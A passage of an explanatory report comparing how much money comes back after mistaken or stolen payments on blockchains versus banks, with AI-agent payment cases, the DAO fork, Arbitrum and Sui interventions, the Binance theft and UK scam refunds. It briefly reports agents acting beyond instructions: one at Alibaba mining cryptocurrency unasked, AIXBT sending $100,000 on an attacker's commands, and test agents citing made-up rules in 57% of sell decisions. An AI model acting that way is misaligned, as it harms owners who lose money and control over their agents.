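Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, meaning loans that nobody was going to repay. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the net loss of 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. Adding the two figures would count some of the harm twice. Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH worth $2,200 and borrowed $1,000, and a trader then repaid $1 of the loan and took the token. Under the plan, the borrower's loss is $2,199, but the borrower still has the $1,000 and now has little reason to repay the remaining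 $999, which becomes bad debt. The borrower and the lenders together lost $2,199, the same amount the trader gained. The combined harm was therefore at least $2.68 million, but less than the two figures' sum of $4.46 million.

### What an exchange would have cancelled

A stock exchange would probably have undone the Moonwell liquidations. The sales were 99.9% below the market price, far outside the 3% guideline for expensive shares, and price bands would most likely have blocked them during regular hours. Of the cases here, finality plausibly cost the most in this one, because an exchange's rule for cancelling trades depends on how far the price is from the market rather than on anyone's intentions.

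A smaller error at Aave, another lending service, shows how narrow that rule is. A misconfigured limit held the price of a similar token about 2.85% below the market and caused wrongful liquidations, according to *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (TokenLogic, 2026). The proposal doesn't attribute the error to AI. An exchange looking only at price would have let those trades stand, because 2.85% is just inside the 3% guideline. TokenLogic still proposed that Aave refund users the full 512.19 ether, about 30% of which Aave had already recovered.

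Moonwell's compensation plan offered borrowers about $310,000 at once, or 12% of their losses, and the rest over up to 12 months out of future revenue. Moonwell's token holders had to approve the plan, and any money that borrowers did not claim within the year would expire. Even if Moonwell paid in full, borrowers could wait up to a year for compensation that an exchange could have settled the same day.

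A limit on the price would have helped, but a spending limit on the AI tool would not, because the tool didn't spend anything. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy told critics that an automated test would catch this kind of error whoever wrote the code, but Moonwell's tests did not check whether prices were plausible. A rule in the oracle that rejected any sudden fall of 99.9% would also have caught the error after the update went live.

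### Smaller payments and ordinary bills

The duplicate swap of 200 USDT in Yin's system, described earlier, was a more ordinary mistake than either of these. If the agent had paid an invoice twice by ACH, its owner's bank could have tried to reverse the duplicate within five banking days. A duplicate order for shares at a normal price would have stood, as most of Knight Capital's trades did. A spending limit of $200 per day would have blocked the second swap, but a limit of $200 per payment allows any number of $200 payments.

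Agents can also cause large losses without a blockchain. *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill* (gipyeong-lee, 2026) describes an agent that ran up $6,531 in charges at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, while working unattended in May 2026. DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* discusses a $47,000 bill for another agent's use of a paid online service.

A credit card would have given these owners little protection. The providers supplied what the agents ordered and charged the advertised price, so the charges don't look like billing errors, and any refund would depend on the provider's goodwill. The owners were still better placed than Pash, because a provider who bills afterwards is a known company with a reason to keep its customers. A hard limit on spending would have been enough protection in both cases. Rodrigo Coelho, who runs the software company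 Edge & Node, warns in the DeFi Rate article against relying on the agent's own application to enforce such limits, since a bug that causes runaway spending may also disable the limit.

### What case reports leave out

Few well-documented cases involve an agent losing money on a blockchain purely through its own mistake. Marino and Juels open their paper with three mishaps, and only the one involving the agent Lobstar Wilde fits that description. An agent at Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency without instructions, but it didn't send a payment to anyone. An agent called AIXBT sent away $100,000 of ether because of an attacker's commands, so that loss was a theft.

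A handful of cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many payments went right. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) collects headlines that put the total value of agents' payments at $73 million and the number of payments at 176 million. If both figures describe the same payments, the average is about 41 cents. If one in 1,000 were a mistake of average size, there would be 176,000 mistakes, hardly any of them worth reporting. Together they would cost about $73,000, which is less than twice what treasure David made in fifteen minutes.

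*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing totals needed to calculate error rates. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded 12 tokens with their owners' ether. They made about 300,000 transactions worth roughly $20 million, an average of about $67 each. Of the trades that passed the system's checks, 99.9% settled, meaning that the network carried them out. Settlement doesn't show that the owner wanted the trade, since Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer also settled.

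The pre-launch tests in the same study come closer to measuring mistakes. At one stage, the agents cited rules they had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. Changes to the instructions cut this to 3%. In another test, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders within three hours because a token's price was crashing, although its holders were due compensation that could make it worth keeping. The agents were also allowed to put up to 33% of the money into one token, but they treated this limit as a target, and some kept trading to get back to it.

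Nobody lost real savings in these tests, but they show what an unreported loss might look like. Each trade in the live market carried a 2.3% fee, so a needless sale of average size would cost its owner about $1.50, plus or minus the effect of any later price change. No conventional exchange would cancel such a sale, because the price was normal. A limit on trade size wouldn't prevent it either, though it would keep each mistake small. Owners in the live market could set that limit from 5% to 100% of the balance. The agents could not withdraw funds, so none of them could have given its holdings to a stranger.

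Case reports also omit mistakes caught in time. In a separate evaluation by Barton and colleagues, one language model built a correct swap 87% of the time, and a newer version did so 96% of the time. Checks and other improvements around the newer model raised its rate to 99.9%. Without them, about one swap in 25 would have gone wrong in some way, but a list of losses would not include those failures.

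Agents' mistakes are hard to identify by searching the blockchain itself. The ledger records every payment an agent makes there but doesn't mark which ones were mistaken, and often only the owner knows what the agent was supposed to do. Pash's case became public because the agent had an audience and announced the error itself. A company whose agent overpaid a supplier would have good reason to settle the matter privately.

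Relying on news reports also distorts comparisons between payment systems. Reporters rarely write about a misdirected payment that a bank returns after two days, but they may cover an unrecoverable loss of the same size for months. News reports will therefore include too few of the mistakes that banks correct, and will make blockchain payments look worse by comparison than they are.

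## Blockchain transfers that were undone after all

Some large blockchain losses have been recovered. Since 2016, developers, validators, a security council and stablecoin issuers have all moved or frozen tokens without the holder's signature. Marino and Juels are right that a sender can't reverse a blockchain payment alone, but their broader claim that nobody can is too strong. These interventions were almost all responses to thefts, however, so they offer limited help to someone whose agent has paid the wrong contractor.

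### How Ethereum took back the DAO's ether

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016 an attacker drained about $50 million of its ether, according to the DAO Wiki, through a bug that allowed repeated withdrawals within a single request. The attacker couldn't spend the ether for several weeks because the fund's rules kept it in a new contract. During that time, friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016) and partly succeeded.

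Ethereum's developers then wrote new software for the whole network. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) explained beforehand that, at block 1,920,000, the software would move the ether in a published list of accounts to a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The network reached that block on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether had moved. This was much more than the attacker had taken, because it included ether that the friendly hackers had secured. Investors had already received about 4.5 million ether, and roughly 85% of miners were using the new version.

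Buterin's term for the fork, an "irregular state change", is more accurate than Fortune's description of it as a full rollback that rewrote the ledger. The theft and a month of everyone else's payments stayed in the record. The software changed certain balances from one block onward, so the fork worked like a payment in the other direction that the holder of the money never signed.

A fork binds only the people who adopt it. Some users and miners objected and kept the old chain running, where the attacker still had the ether, and it survives as Ethereum Classic. Buterin warned that the split also exposed users to replay attacks, in which somebody copies a payment signed for one chain onto the other, so a person who meant to pay once could end up paying on both.

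### Validators and a security council

Later interventions were quicker and disrupted other users less. On 22 May 2025 attackers stole about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. They moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators blocked their addresses, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. The other $162 million, or 73%, was frozen on Sui.

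Blocking the addresses didn't return the stolen funds, so Cetus asked for a vote on restoring them. The Sui Foundation organised the vote, weighted votes by stake and excluded its own. To pass, the proposal needed more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, with more in favour than against. Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes and that the vote closed early on 29 May, a week after the theft.

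The resulting software update let one address act in place of the hackers' two addresses, but only for two transactions the developers had specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that needs four of six keys to send funds. Cetus, the foundation and the security auditor OtterSec each held two keys. Cetus planned to cover the missing $61 million from its reserves and a loan from the foundation.

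Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions cheaply and records them on Ethereum, gives similar powers to far fewer people. It has a security council of 12 members, and any nine of them can replace its core contracts immediately. In April 2026 they used this power on ether stolen from KelpDAO, another blockchain finance project. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the steps:

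1. The council replaced the code of the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a transaction in somebody else's name.
2. It used the function to move 30,766 ether from the thief's address to a holding address.
3. It put the original code back.

The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports a total theft of $292 million, so the council secured about 24% of the stolen funds within about three days.

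The council did the same on 30 October, after a much larger theft from the exchange Binance. It took 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, together worth some $30 million. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains that the forced transfers used up the next transaction numbers on the thief's account, which invalidated any payments the thief had signed in advance for those numbers.

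On all three networks, the rule that only a key holder can move tokens is part of the software, which can be changed if enough people agree. This required the agreement of most of the network on Ethereum, a majority of the voting stake on Sui, and nine people on Arbitrum.

### Freezing stablecoins before the thief sells them

A stablecoin issuer can block an address without changing the blockchain's rules, because the contract that holds the balances can include a list of blocked addresses that the issuer adds to. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody can block an address in this way.

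Stablecoin issuers quickly froze some of the money stolen from Binance on 29 October 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* attributes the theft to a North Korean group that emptied wallets on ten blockchains. Tether, which issues USDT, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main withdrawals, and Circle froze $823 million of USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Further freezes brought the final total to about 44% of the stolen money, according to the analytics firm Elliptic, cited in Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

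The thief used the first minutes to exchange tokens that an issuer could freeze for tokens that nobody could freeze. In one wallet, $325 million of USDT became about 122,300 ether, worth some $285 million, in roughly 20 minutes. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) calculates a loss of more than 12% on the exchange and calls it the price of leaving the issuers' reach, but adds that the size and urgency of the trade also made it expensive. The exchange was still worthwhile for the thief, because keeping the USDT would have been better only if the chance of a freeze was below about 12%, and the freezes that followed caught another $175 million of stablecoins moving through other wallets. Afterwards the thief still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin.

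The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes. Tether took more than twice as long to react to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Even if LOBSTAR had had an issuer able and willing to freeze the tokens, a response at Tether's speed would have come too late.

A sale also changes who would lose money in a freeze. The professional traders who bought the $325 million of USDT paid for it with ether. If the issuer had frozen those tokens after the sale, it would have shifted part of Binance's loss to the traders, and the thief would have kept the ether. Stock exchanges face the same difficulty when they cancel a trade after the seller has spent the proceeds.

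Speed matters much less if the recipient is honest. The contractor in the running example can repay the $200 weeks later from any money they have, whatever happened to the original tokens.

### From a freeze to a refund

A freeze stops the holder from spending the tokens but doesn't compensate the victims, which can take a long time. After the KelpDAO theft, Arbitrum's token holders had to approve any release of the frozen ether. In May 2026, about 91% of the votes favoured giving it to a group that was compensating the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

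By then a law firm had served Arbitrum with a restraining notice on behalf of victims of other crimes, who held unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran. Everyone agreed that the ether was stolen, but the firm argued that if North Korean hackers had taken it, it was now North Korean property and could go towards those debts instead of back to the victims of the theft. The Defiant reports that a court let the release process continue without deciding whether the creditors could eventually claim the money.

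The Binance money went through similar stages. The FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, as Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports, and the US government is seeking $1.1 billion of USDC in court. *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026) explains why the government's claim doesn't settle who will receive the money. As of 22 November, more than three weeks after the theft, Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026).

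Within two days Binance (2026) had covered 90% of the loss from an emergency fund, an insurance fund and its own treasury, and it later replaced the rest. The recovery fraction for customers was therefore 1, although nobody had reversed the theft. Binance was solvent and absorbed the loss, much as American Express has promised to do for some agents' errors.

Exchanges can come closer to reversing a payment when both parties have accounts at the same exchange. If an agent pays a designer this way, the exchange can record the payment in its own database without using a blockchain. It can then correct a mistake with another entry, as a bank can, though its ability to do so doesn't give the customer a right to demand it. If the recipient has already withdrawn the money to an outside wallet, a correction would leave the exchange short. The exchange can also pause withdrawals, as Binance did after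 the theft.

Like Binance, courts have no control over the ledger. They can only give orders to people and companies. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reports that Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order for that amount from courts in Abu Dhabi. A stablecoin issuer or an exchange that receives such an order can carry it out. For stolen bitcoin in the thief's own wallets, Binance gave notice of the orders through Bitcoin transactions, according to Thompson (2026) in *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*. A notice can't stop the thief from moving the coins, but it may make other people more reluctant to accept them. The thief can undermine this by using coinjoins, which combine many people's payments so that outsiders can't easily tell whose coins are whose. Radar Digital reports that $149 million of the stolen bitcoin had gone into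 them.

A court is more useful for the $200 invoice, because the owner knows the contractor, who can repay in ordinary dollars. The obstacle is the cost of going to court, which would be the same if the owner had paid by bank transfer.

### The dispute over intervention

Few people object to taking money back from a thief. The disagreement is about what else the same power could do.

After the DAO fork, Fortune reported complaints about conflicts of interest and compromised principles. People who had put money into the DAO stood to gain from the fork, and some of them had influence over Ethereum. Opponents also thought a ledger whose users could vote to change a balance offered little advantage over a bank.

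Arbitrum's users debated more practical questions in replies to the council's announcement. Supporters wrote that the council's powers had never been secret, and that the ether would have been gone before an ordinary vote ended. Robby Greenfield, who called the transfer the right decision, pointed out that the council had shown it could act as any address. The council had removed the function afterwards but could add it again for another purpose. He contrasted the council with the lending service Aave, whose slower governance had failed to adjust its risk settings in time during the same crisis, when about $8 billion was exposed.

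Other replies asked for a published policy stating what justifies an emergency transfer, who may request one, and what the council must disclose afterwards. One user noted that the authorities seemed to have asked for this one. That may have been welcome in a case of theft, but a government could also ask for a political opponent's savings. If nobody had the power to make such transfers, the council could truthfully say it can't comply. It can no longer say that, and the creditors' notice in May shows how soon after the first use outsiders will try to claim what the council holds.

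A stablecoin's issuer alone decides whether to freeze its tokens. In the Binance case, one of the issuers, World Liberty Financial, which has links to President Trump's family, froze $27.8 million of its token USD1. Nobody seems to have objected to that freeze, but if an issuer blocks a holder by mistake, the holder has to persuade the same issuer to reverse the block.

The procedures on Sui and Arbitrum partly reduce the danger, because both networks stopped the money quickly and left the question of who should get it to a later vote. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the voters can give the money back, and the holder has lost only the use of it for a while. The earlier argument for waiting also applies to the people who intervene, since they can act on weaker evidence when their own action is reversible. Sui's procedure is safer because the update covered only two known transactions,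 whereas the function Arbitrum's council added could have moved anybody's ether.

Critics are right that a good outcome in April doesn't show much about how the next request will be handled. But the dispute has mostly had little bearing on owners of AI agents, because nobody has offered to use the power to undo transfers for them.

### Mistakes rather than thefts

The table sets the thefts beside one payment that the sender simply got wrong.

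| Case | Trigger | Who acted | Time | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Theft | Ethereum's developers, miners and users | 33 days to the fork | All the ether in the listed accounts |
| Cetus, 2025 | Theft | Sui's validators | 7 days to the vote's result | About 73% |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Theft | Arbitrum's council | About 3 days at most | About 24% |
| Binance, 2026 | Theft | Stablecoin issuers and Arbitrum's council | 37 minutes to the first large freeze | About 44% frozen |
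| Paxos's fee, 2023 | Sender's error | The recipient | Less than a week | 100% |

In the last case, the financial company Paxos paid a fee of about 20 bitcoin, then worth some $500,000, to send roughly $2,000. The mining pool F2Pool, which had collected the fee, returned it without needing a vote or special power. Forcing the refund by changing Bitcoin's software would have been far more contentious.

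Validators have also been willing to correct a platform's error. Stellar's *Addressing state archival inconsistencies* describes a bug in how the Stellar blockchain archives some entries and later restores them. In its example, an account with a balance of 10 receives 15, but the network archives the old version, so the account is restored with 10 instead of 25. The main validators said they would support an update to restore the correct balances. This was an easier decision than reversing a mistaken payment would be, because the network's history showed the correct balances and no account holder had done anything wrong.

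The Ethereum community has also declined to undo a mistake. In November 2017, someone accidentally disabled shared code used by hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity, which locked up more than 500,000 ether. The case for restoring access would seem very strong, because the loss was large, had many victims and benefited no thief. But the community didn't adopt a proposal to do so, even though it had changed the ledger for the DAO less than two years earlier.

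In the cases here, none of these powers has rescued an ordinary sender who mistyped an address or an amount. A valid signature doesn't rule out intervention, since the thief's transactions in the Binance case had valid signatures too. But Binance could point to billions of dollars leaving ten blockchains in minutes. A payer who reports a mistake has usually made a payment that looks like any other, and may be lying. For example, a buyer who has received a dataset and regrets the price has a reason to claim that their agent paid the wrong address. To tell real mistakes from false claims, an issuer or council would have to see the owner's instructions and hear the recipient's side, which is the kind of mediation Nakamoto wanted payments to avoid.

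The sums are also too small to justify such measures. Nine members of Arbitrum's council might reasonably replace a core contract to save $71 million, but the effort and the risk of breaking something would far outweigh a $200 invoice. A stablecoin issuer could block one address much more easily. But if an employee spent an hour examining the claim, at a cost of $60, the issuer would spend 30% of the payment before returning anything. It would also be freezing the tokens of a contractor who may have done nothing wrong.

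Tokens sent to an address for which no one holds a key are a more promising candidate for reversal. Arbitrum's override works without the key, so it could in principle return those tokens to the sender, and no recipient would lose anything. The council would have to be sure that the key didn't exist, which is hard to show for an ordinary address. It would also have to decide why this sender deserved an emergency transfer when others didn't. A general rule would be fairer than case-by-case exceptions, and some designers have proposed tokens with a built-in period for reversals.

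Until something like that is in wide use, the owner of a misdirected payment depends on the recipient to return it. F2Pool was a known company with a public reputation and plenty of other income. The X user who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens kept the proceeds.

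## How much mistaken or stolen money comes back

The gap between banks and blockchains in how much money is returned is smaller than one might expect. In 2025, Brazilian banks recovered an average of 9.3% of the money that customers contested on Pix, the country's instant payment system. Victims of cryptocurrency hacks got back about 7% of what thieves took that year. British banks refunded well over half of what their customers lost to scams, but they owed those refunds whether or not anyone recovered the money.

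The recovery fraction, *r*, includes both money returned by the recipient and money reimbursed by a bank, because the owner is better off either way. Getting money back from the recipient depends largely on speed, while reimbursement depends on a company's promise or legal duty to pay. Nearly all of these figures measure fraud, whereas an agent's own mistake usually involves no criminal.

### Money recovered from the recipient

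The Brazilian figure comes from Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), an October presentation. At the time, banks could block money only in the first account that received it, and thieves quickly moved it to many others. A newer version of the refund mechanism has traced money through later accounts since 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 and the first account is already empty. Requests to four later recipients bring back 200, nothing, 50 and 750, so the victim recovers everything. This example only illustrates the procedure, and the 9.3% predates the newer version, so neither shows how well tracing works in practice.

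American figures are much higher, but they measure how much money was frozen. When someone reports a fraudulent transfer, an FBI team can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,900 such cases in 2025, in which criminals tried to take $1.164 billion and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. For transfers within the United States the share was 61%, which the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* calls a "recovery rate", but frozen money hasn't necessarily reached the victim. In one case from March 2025, several victims had paid into the same frozen account.

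The 58% also comes from a small and unusual group of cases. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and the team acted on about 0.4% of them. The average case involved almost $300,000, compared with an average loss of about $21,000 across all complaints. The team forwards a case to the receiving bank only if it meets certain criteria, and little money is left to freeze if the victim notices after a month. The $679 million is only 3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. That percentage is too low as an estimate for bank transfers, because the total includes cash, gift cards and more than $11 billion of losses involving cryptocurrency, and the $679 million leaves out any money that banks recovered without the FBI.

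Whether money comes back can depend as much on who asks for it as on when they ask. In August 2025, a group of home buyers wired $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The buyers told their own bank, and the real lawyers tried without success to reach the receiving bank. When the FBI asked, the full amount was still in the account, and the receiving bank put it on hold. The owner of an AI agent that has paid the wrong contractor couldn't get this help from the FBI, because nobody has committed a crime.

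Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) counts $4.04 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 255 hacks, with about 7% returned. In roughly 76% of the hacks, the thief moved the funds before the theft became public. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT* shows that recoveries have since increased. In the first half of 2025, victims recovered some money in 5 of 119 incidents, and 4.6% of the value stolen. A year later, those figures were 16 of 224 incidents and 10.86% of the value. Global Ledger links the increase to earlier public disclosure, but with so few recoveries, one or two large ones could account for much of it. For example, the roughly $2.8 billion frozen after the Binance theft is around ten times everything returned in 2025.

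Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hacks Swipe Nearly $3 Billion In 2025 Despite Fewer Attacks* (2025) cites figures from another security firm, SlowMist, on 18 incidents in which victims or authorities recovered or froze some of the money. They recovered or froze about $387 million of the $1.95 billion stolen in those incidents, or 20%. The share falls to 13% when thefts in which nothing was recovered or frozen are included, since SlowMist's total for the year was $2.935 billion in 200 incidents (Unlock Blockchain, 2025).

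### Money refunded by a bank

The highest recovery figures come from Britain, which requires banks to reimburse scam victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks returned £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88% of the value of the claims they judged reimbursable. They judged 301,500 of about 438,300 claims reimbursable. The rest included disputes with sellers and payments that the scheme doesn't cover.

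Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study the regulator commissioned, instead divides refunds by all confirmed scam losses, including most of those outside the scheme. Banks refunded 65% of these losses after the requirement took effect, up from 54% before. This measure is closer to *r* because a customer whose claim falls outside the rules has still lost the money.

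Even 65% may be too high for victims as a whole. In a January 2025 survey that Frontier Economics cites, only half of scam victims had asked for their money back. If those who didn't ask lost as much on average, banks refunded about 33% of all losses. People are probably less likely to ask for a refund when the loss is small, so the true share should be between 33% and 65%.

Refunds also ranged from 21% to 94% of confirmed losses, depending on the bank, though differences in record-keeping explain some of this. In 2023, before refunds became compulsory, banks that followed a voluntary code returned 68% of their customers' losses and other banks returned 17%. The 17% excludes TSB, which had promised to refund fraud victims without joining the code. Frontier Economics notes that including TSB raises the figure to 48%.

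| Losses | Period | Money returned | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Pix payments | 2025, to October at the latest | Recovered from the receiving account | All contested value | 9.3% | Banco Central do Brasil |
| Fraudulent US and international transfers | 2025 | $679m frozen | $1.164bn in 3,900 selected cases | 58% | FBI |
| Cryptocurrency hacks | 2025 | Returned | $4.04bn in 255 hacks | About 7% | Global Ledger |
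| Cryptocurrency hacks | First half of 2026 | Returned | Value stolen in 224 incidents | 10.86% | Global Ledger |
| Cryptocurrency hacks, SlowMist's count | 2025 | $387m returned or frozen | $2.935bn in 200 incidents | 13% | Digital Money Box, Unlock Blockchain |
| UK scams within the scheme | October 2024 to March 2026 | £316m refunded by banks | Claims judged reimbursable | 88% | Payment Systems Regulator |
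| All confirmed UK scams | January to September 2025 | Refunded by banks | All confirmed losses | 65% | Frontier Economics |

### Mistakes without a thief

None of these series covers a payer who sent money to the wrong person by mistake. The British scheme requires that the payer was deceived. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026), Brazil's mechanism applies to proven scams, fraud and crime. It also applies to some operational failures. The FBI and the cryptocurrency firms count crimes.

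Fraud figures could overstate or understate how much mistakenly sent money comes back. A thief plans to empty the account within minutes, whereas someone who receives a stranger's $200 by accident may not notice it for a week, so more of the money should still be there when the bank asks for it. But the bank has no duty to refund an honest mistake and less reason to freeze the recipient's account. The British figures of 65% and 88% therefore apply to almost none of an agent's own errors. Recovery depends instead on the recipient's willingness to return the money and, for some transfers, on the bank reversing them within a few days.

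Mastercard's estimate of card chargebacks doesn't measure how much money buyers keep, because merchants can win the money back. A useful success rate would divide the amount buyers still have after the merchant's reply and any arbitration by the amount they first disputed. Even that rate would be too high for agents' mistakes, because most of them don't qualify for a dispute. Suppose buyers keep 80% of the money they dispute, but only one in ten of an agent's mistaken purchases qualifies. Disputes then contribute 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to *r*, and the rest of *r* has to come from merchants' voluntary refunds.

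Tokens sent to a wrong address are even harder to count, because an address that has never spent anything may have no key or may belong to someone who is saving. The fraction recovered in individual cases ranges from 0 to 1. The mining pool F2Pool returned all of the fee that Paxos paid by accident, while the owners of the locked Parity wallets recovered none of their 500,000 ether. The simple average of those two fractions is 0.5, but the average weighted by value is almost zero.

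### What refunds cost

Frontier Economics estimates that running the British scheme costs banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, on top of the refunds. Fraud prevention accounts for £31 million to £42 million of this, and the remaining £13 million or so pays for handling claims, disputes between banks and reporting. With roughly 290,000 claims a year, that remainder comes to about £45 per claim. This is small compared with the average reimbursable claim, which pays out a little over £1,000, but on a £200 claim it would equal almost a quarter of the refund.

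Victims who try to recover their money also risk being defrauded again. ASIS International (2026) reports more than 10,500 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about fake recovery services, which approach people who have already lost cryptocurrency and offer to get it back. Estimated losses were $1.4 billion, or about $133,000 per complaint, so the total may include money lost in the original scams. Either way, *k*, the cost of seeking recovery, can be far more than a fee and a few hours of the victim's time.

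False claims seem rare so far. British banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value after concluding that the customer had invented the scam. A few banks told Frontier Economics that they suspect more but can't prove it, so the true share may be higher. Brazil's central bank has already extended the time for contesting a fraudulent refund from 30 to 80 days to protect merchants from a scam that made them lose money twice, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026).

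The British data are also a partial test of whether refunds make people careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and the Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. But the rejection rate depends on banks' decisions as well as customers' behaviour. One bank rejected more than 25% of cases on this ground while others rejected none, and banks said the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it could not have made the rest less careful. A company that runs thousands of agents, by contrast, would know which errors somebody else pays for, and could set its spending limits and checks accordingly.

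The effect on banks is easier to see. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. Unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat anyway, but banks said in interviews that having to pay refunds had led them to invest in prevention. This fits the earlier argument for placing losses on whoever can best avoid them.

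The banks' trade association, UK Finance, reports that scam losses instead rose by 19% in 2025. It dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid. Investment scams can take 18 months to surface, so many of the claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the new rules. Because of the same delay, Frontier's count leaves out scams that nobody has reported yet. The two counts broadly agree when both use the claim date and exclude investment scams. The fall therefore looks real for scams that people notice quickly, but it is uncertain for others. Some criminals may also have switched to international transfers, which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses from these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

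### The recovery fraction in the formula

The invented business from earlier makes ten $200 mistakes, putting $2,000 at risk. The hack figures suggest an *r* of 0.05 to 0.11 on a blockchain, so the business loses between $1,780 and $1,900. The table compares this loss with several bank figures and leaves out *k*.

| Bank figure used for comparison | *r* | Expected loss | Blockchain loss as a multiple |
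|---|---|---|---|
| UK scams within the scheme | 0.88 | $240 | 7.4 to 7.9 |
| All confirmed UK scams | 0.65 | $700 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| FBI cases, if victims get all the frozen money | 0.58 | $840 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| UK banks outside the voluntary code in 2023, without TSB | 0.17 | $1,660 | About 1.1 |
| Pix before tracing | 0.093 | $1,814 | About 1 |

The uncertainty about blockchains hardly affects the result, since doubling *r* from 0.05 to 0.1 reduces the loss by only $100. The multiple ranges from 1 to nearly 8, depending almost entirely on which bank payment the blockchain payment replaces.

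These multiples apply to fraud and need adjusting for an agent's own mistakes. If the owner notices a wrong ACH payment within five banking days and the recipient is honest, *r* could plausibly reach 0.9, well above the FBI's 58%. But some honest recipients would return a blockchain payment too. If half the money came back this way, the blockchain loss would be five times the bank loss. If the owner notices after two weeks, or used an instant payment, recovery on either system depends on the recipient's goodwill, and the multiple falls towards 1. A range of 1 to 5 seems reasonable for mistaken transfers. The 4.75 in the earlier example is near the top of that range and applies to owners who check their accounts often.

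None of the series above measures how much money comes back after an AI agent's mistake. The FBI does have an AI category, with $893 million of losses in 2025, but it covers crimes in which AI played a part. To measure *r* for agents, a wallet company or card network would have to compare each payment with a stored record of what the owner asked for, because waiting for complaints would miss the errors nobody noticed. For every mismatch that the owner confirmed as a mistake, it would then need to record:

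- the amount, the payment system and whether the owner knew the recipient
- how long the owner took to notice
- how much came back within, say, 13 months, and whether the recipient, the merchant or a bank paid it
- what the attempt cost, including attempts that failed

The sample would have to be large. At an error rate of 0.1%, 100,000 payments would include about 100 mistakes. If the owners recovered everything in half of those cases and nothing in the rest, the estimate of *r* would be 0.5, give or take 0.1. A few very large mistakes would make that margin much wider, because *r* has to weight each mistake by its dollar amount.

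## Designs that add refunds, delays or limits to agent payments

Users recover little money from mistaken blockchain payments, partly because most blockchain payment software has no refund procedure. Developers can add one to the token itself or to a contract that holds the money until the seller delivers. They can also give the wallet rules that block some mistaken payments before it signs them. Most refund designs, like the card rules they resemble, protect buyers better against unreliable sellers than against their own agents' wrong choices.

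### Paying for a web service through x402

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe an agent that buys weather data for one cent in USDC. The agent signs a payment that matches the seller's terms, and a facilitator verifies it. According to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), the server then prepares the data, the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server sends the data once the payment has settled.

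The agent therefore pays before it receives the data. If the server crashes after the facilitator submits the payment, or the seller withholds the data, the agent loses its cent. Coinbase, which developed x402, tells sellers that ordinary x402 payments are irreversible once settled, and that to refund a buyer they must send a new transfer. *Refunds* describes the same arrangement for MPP, a competing protocol.

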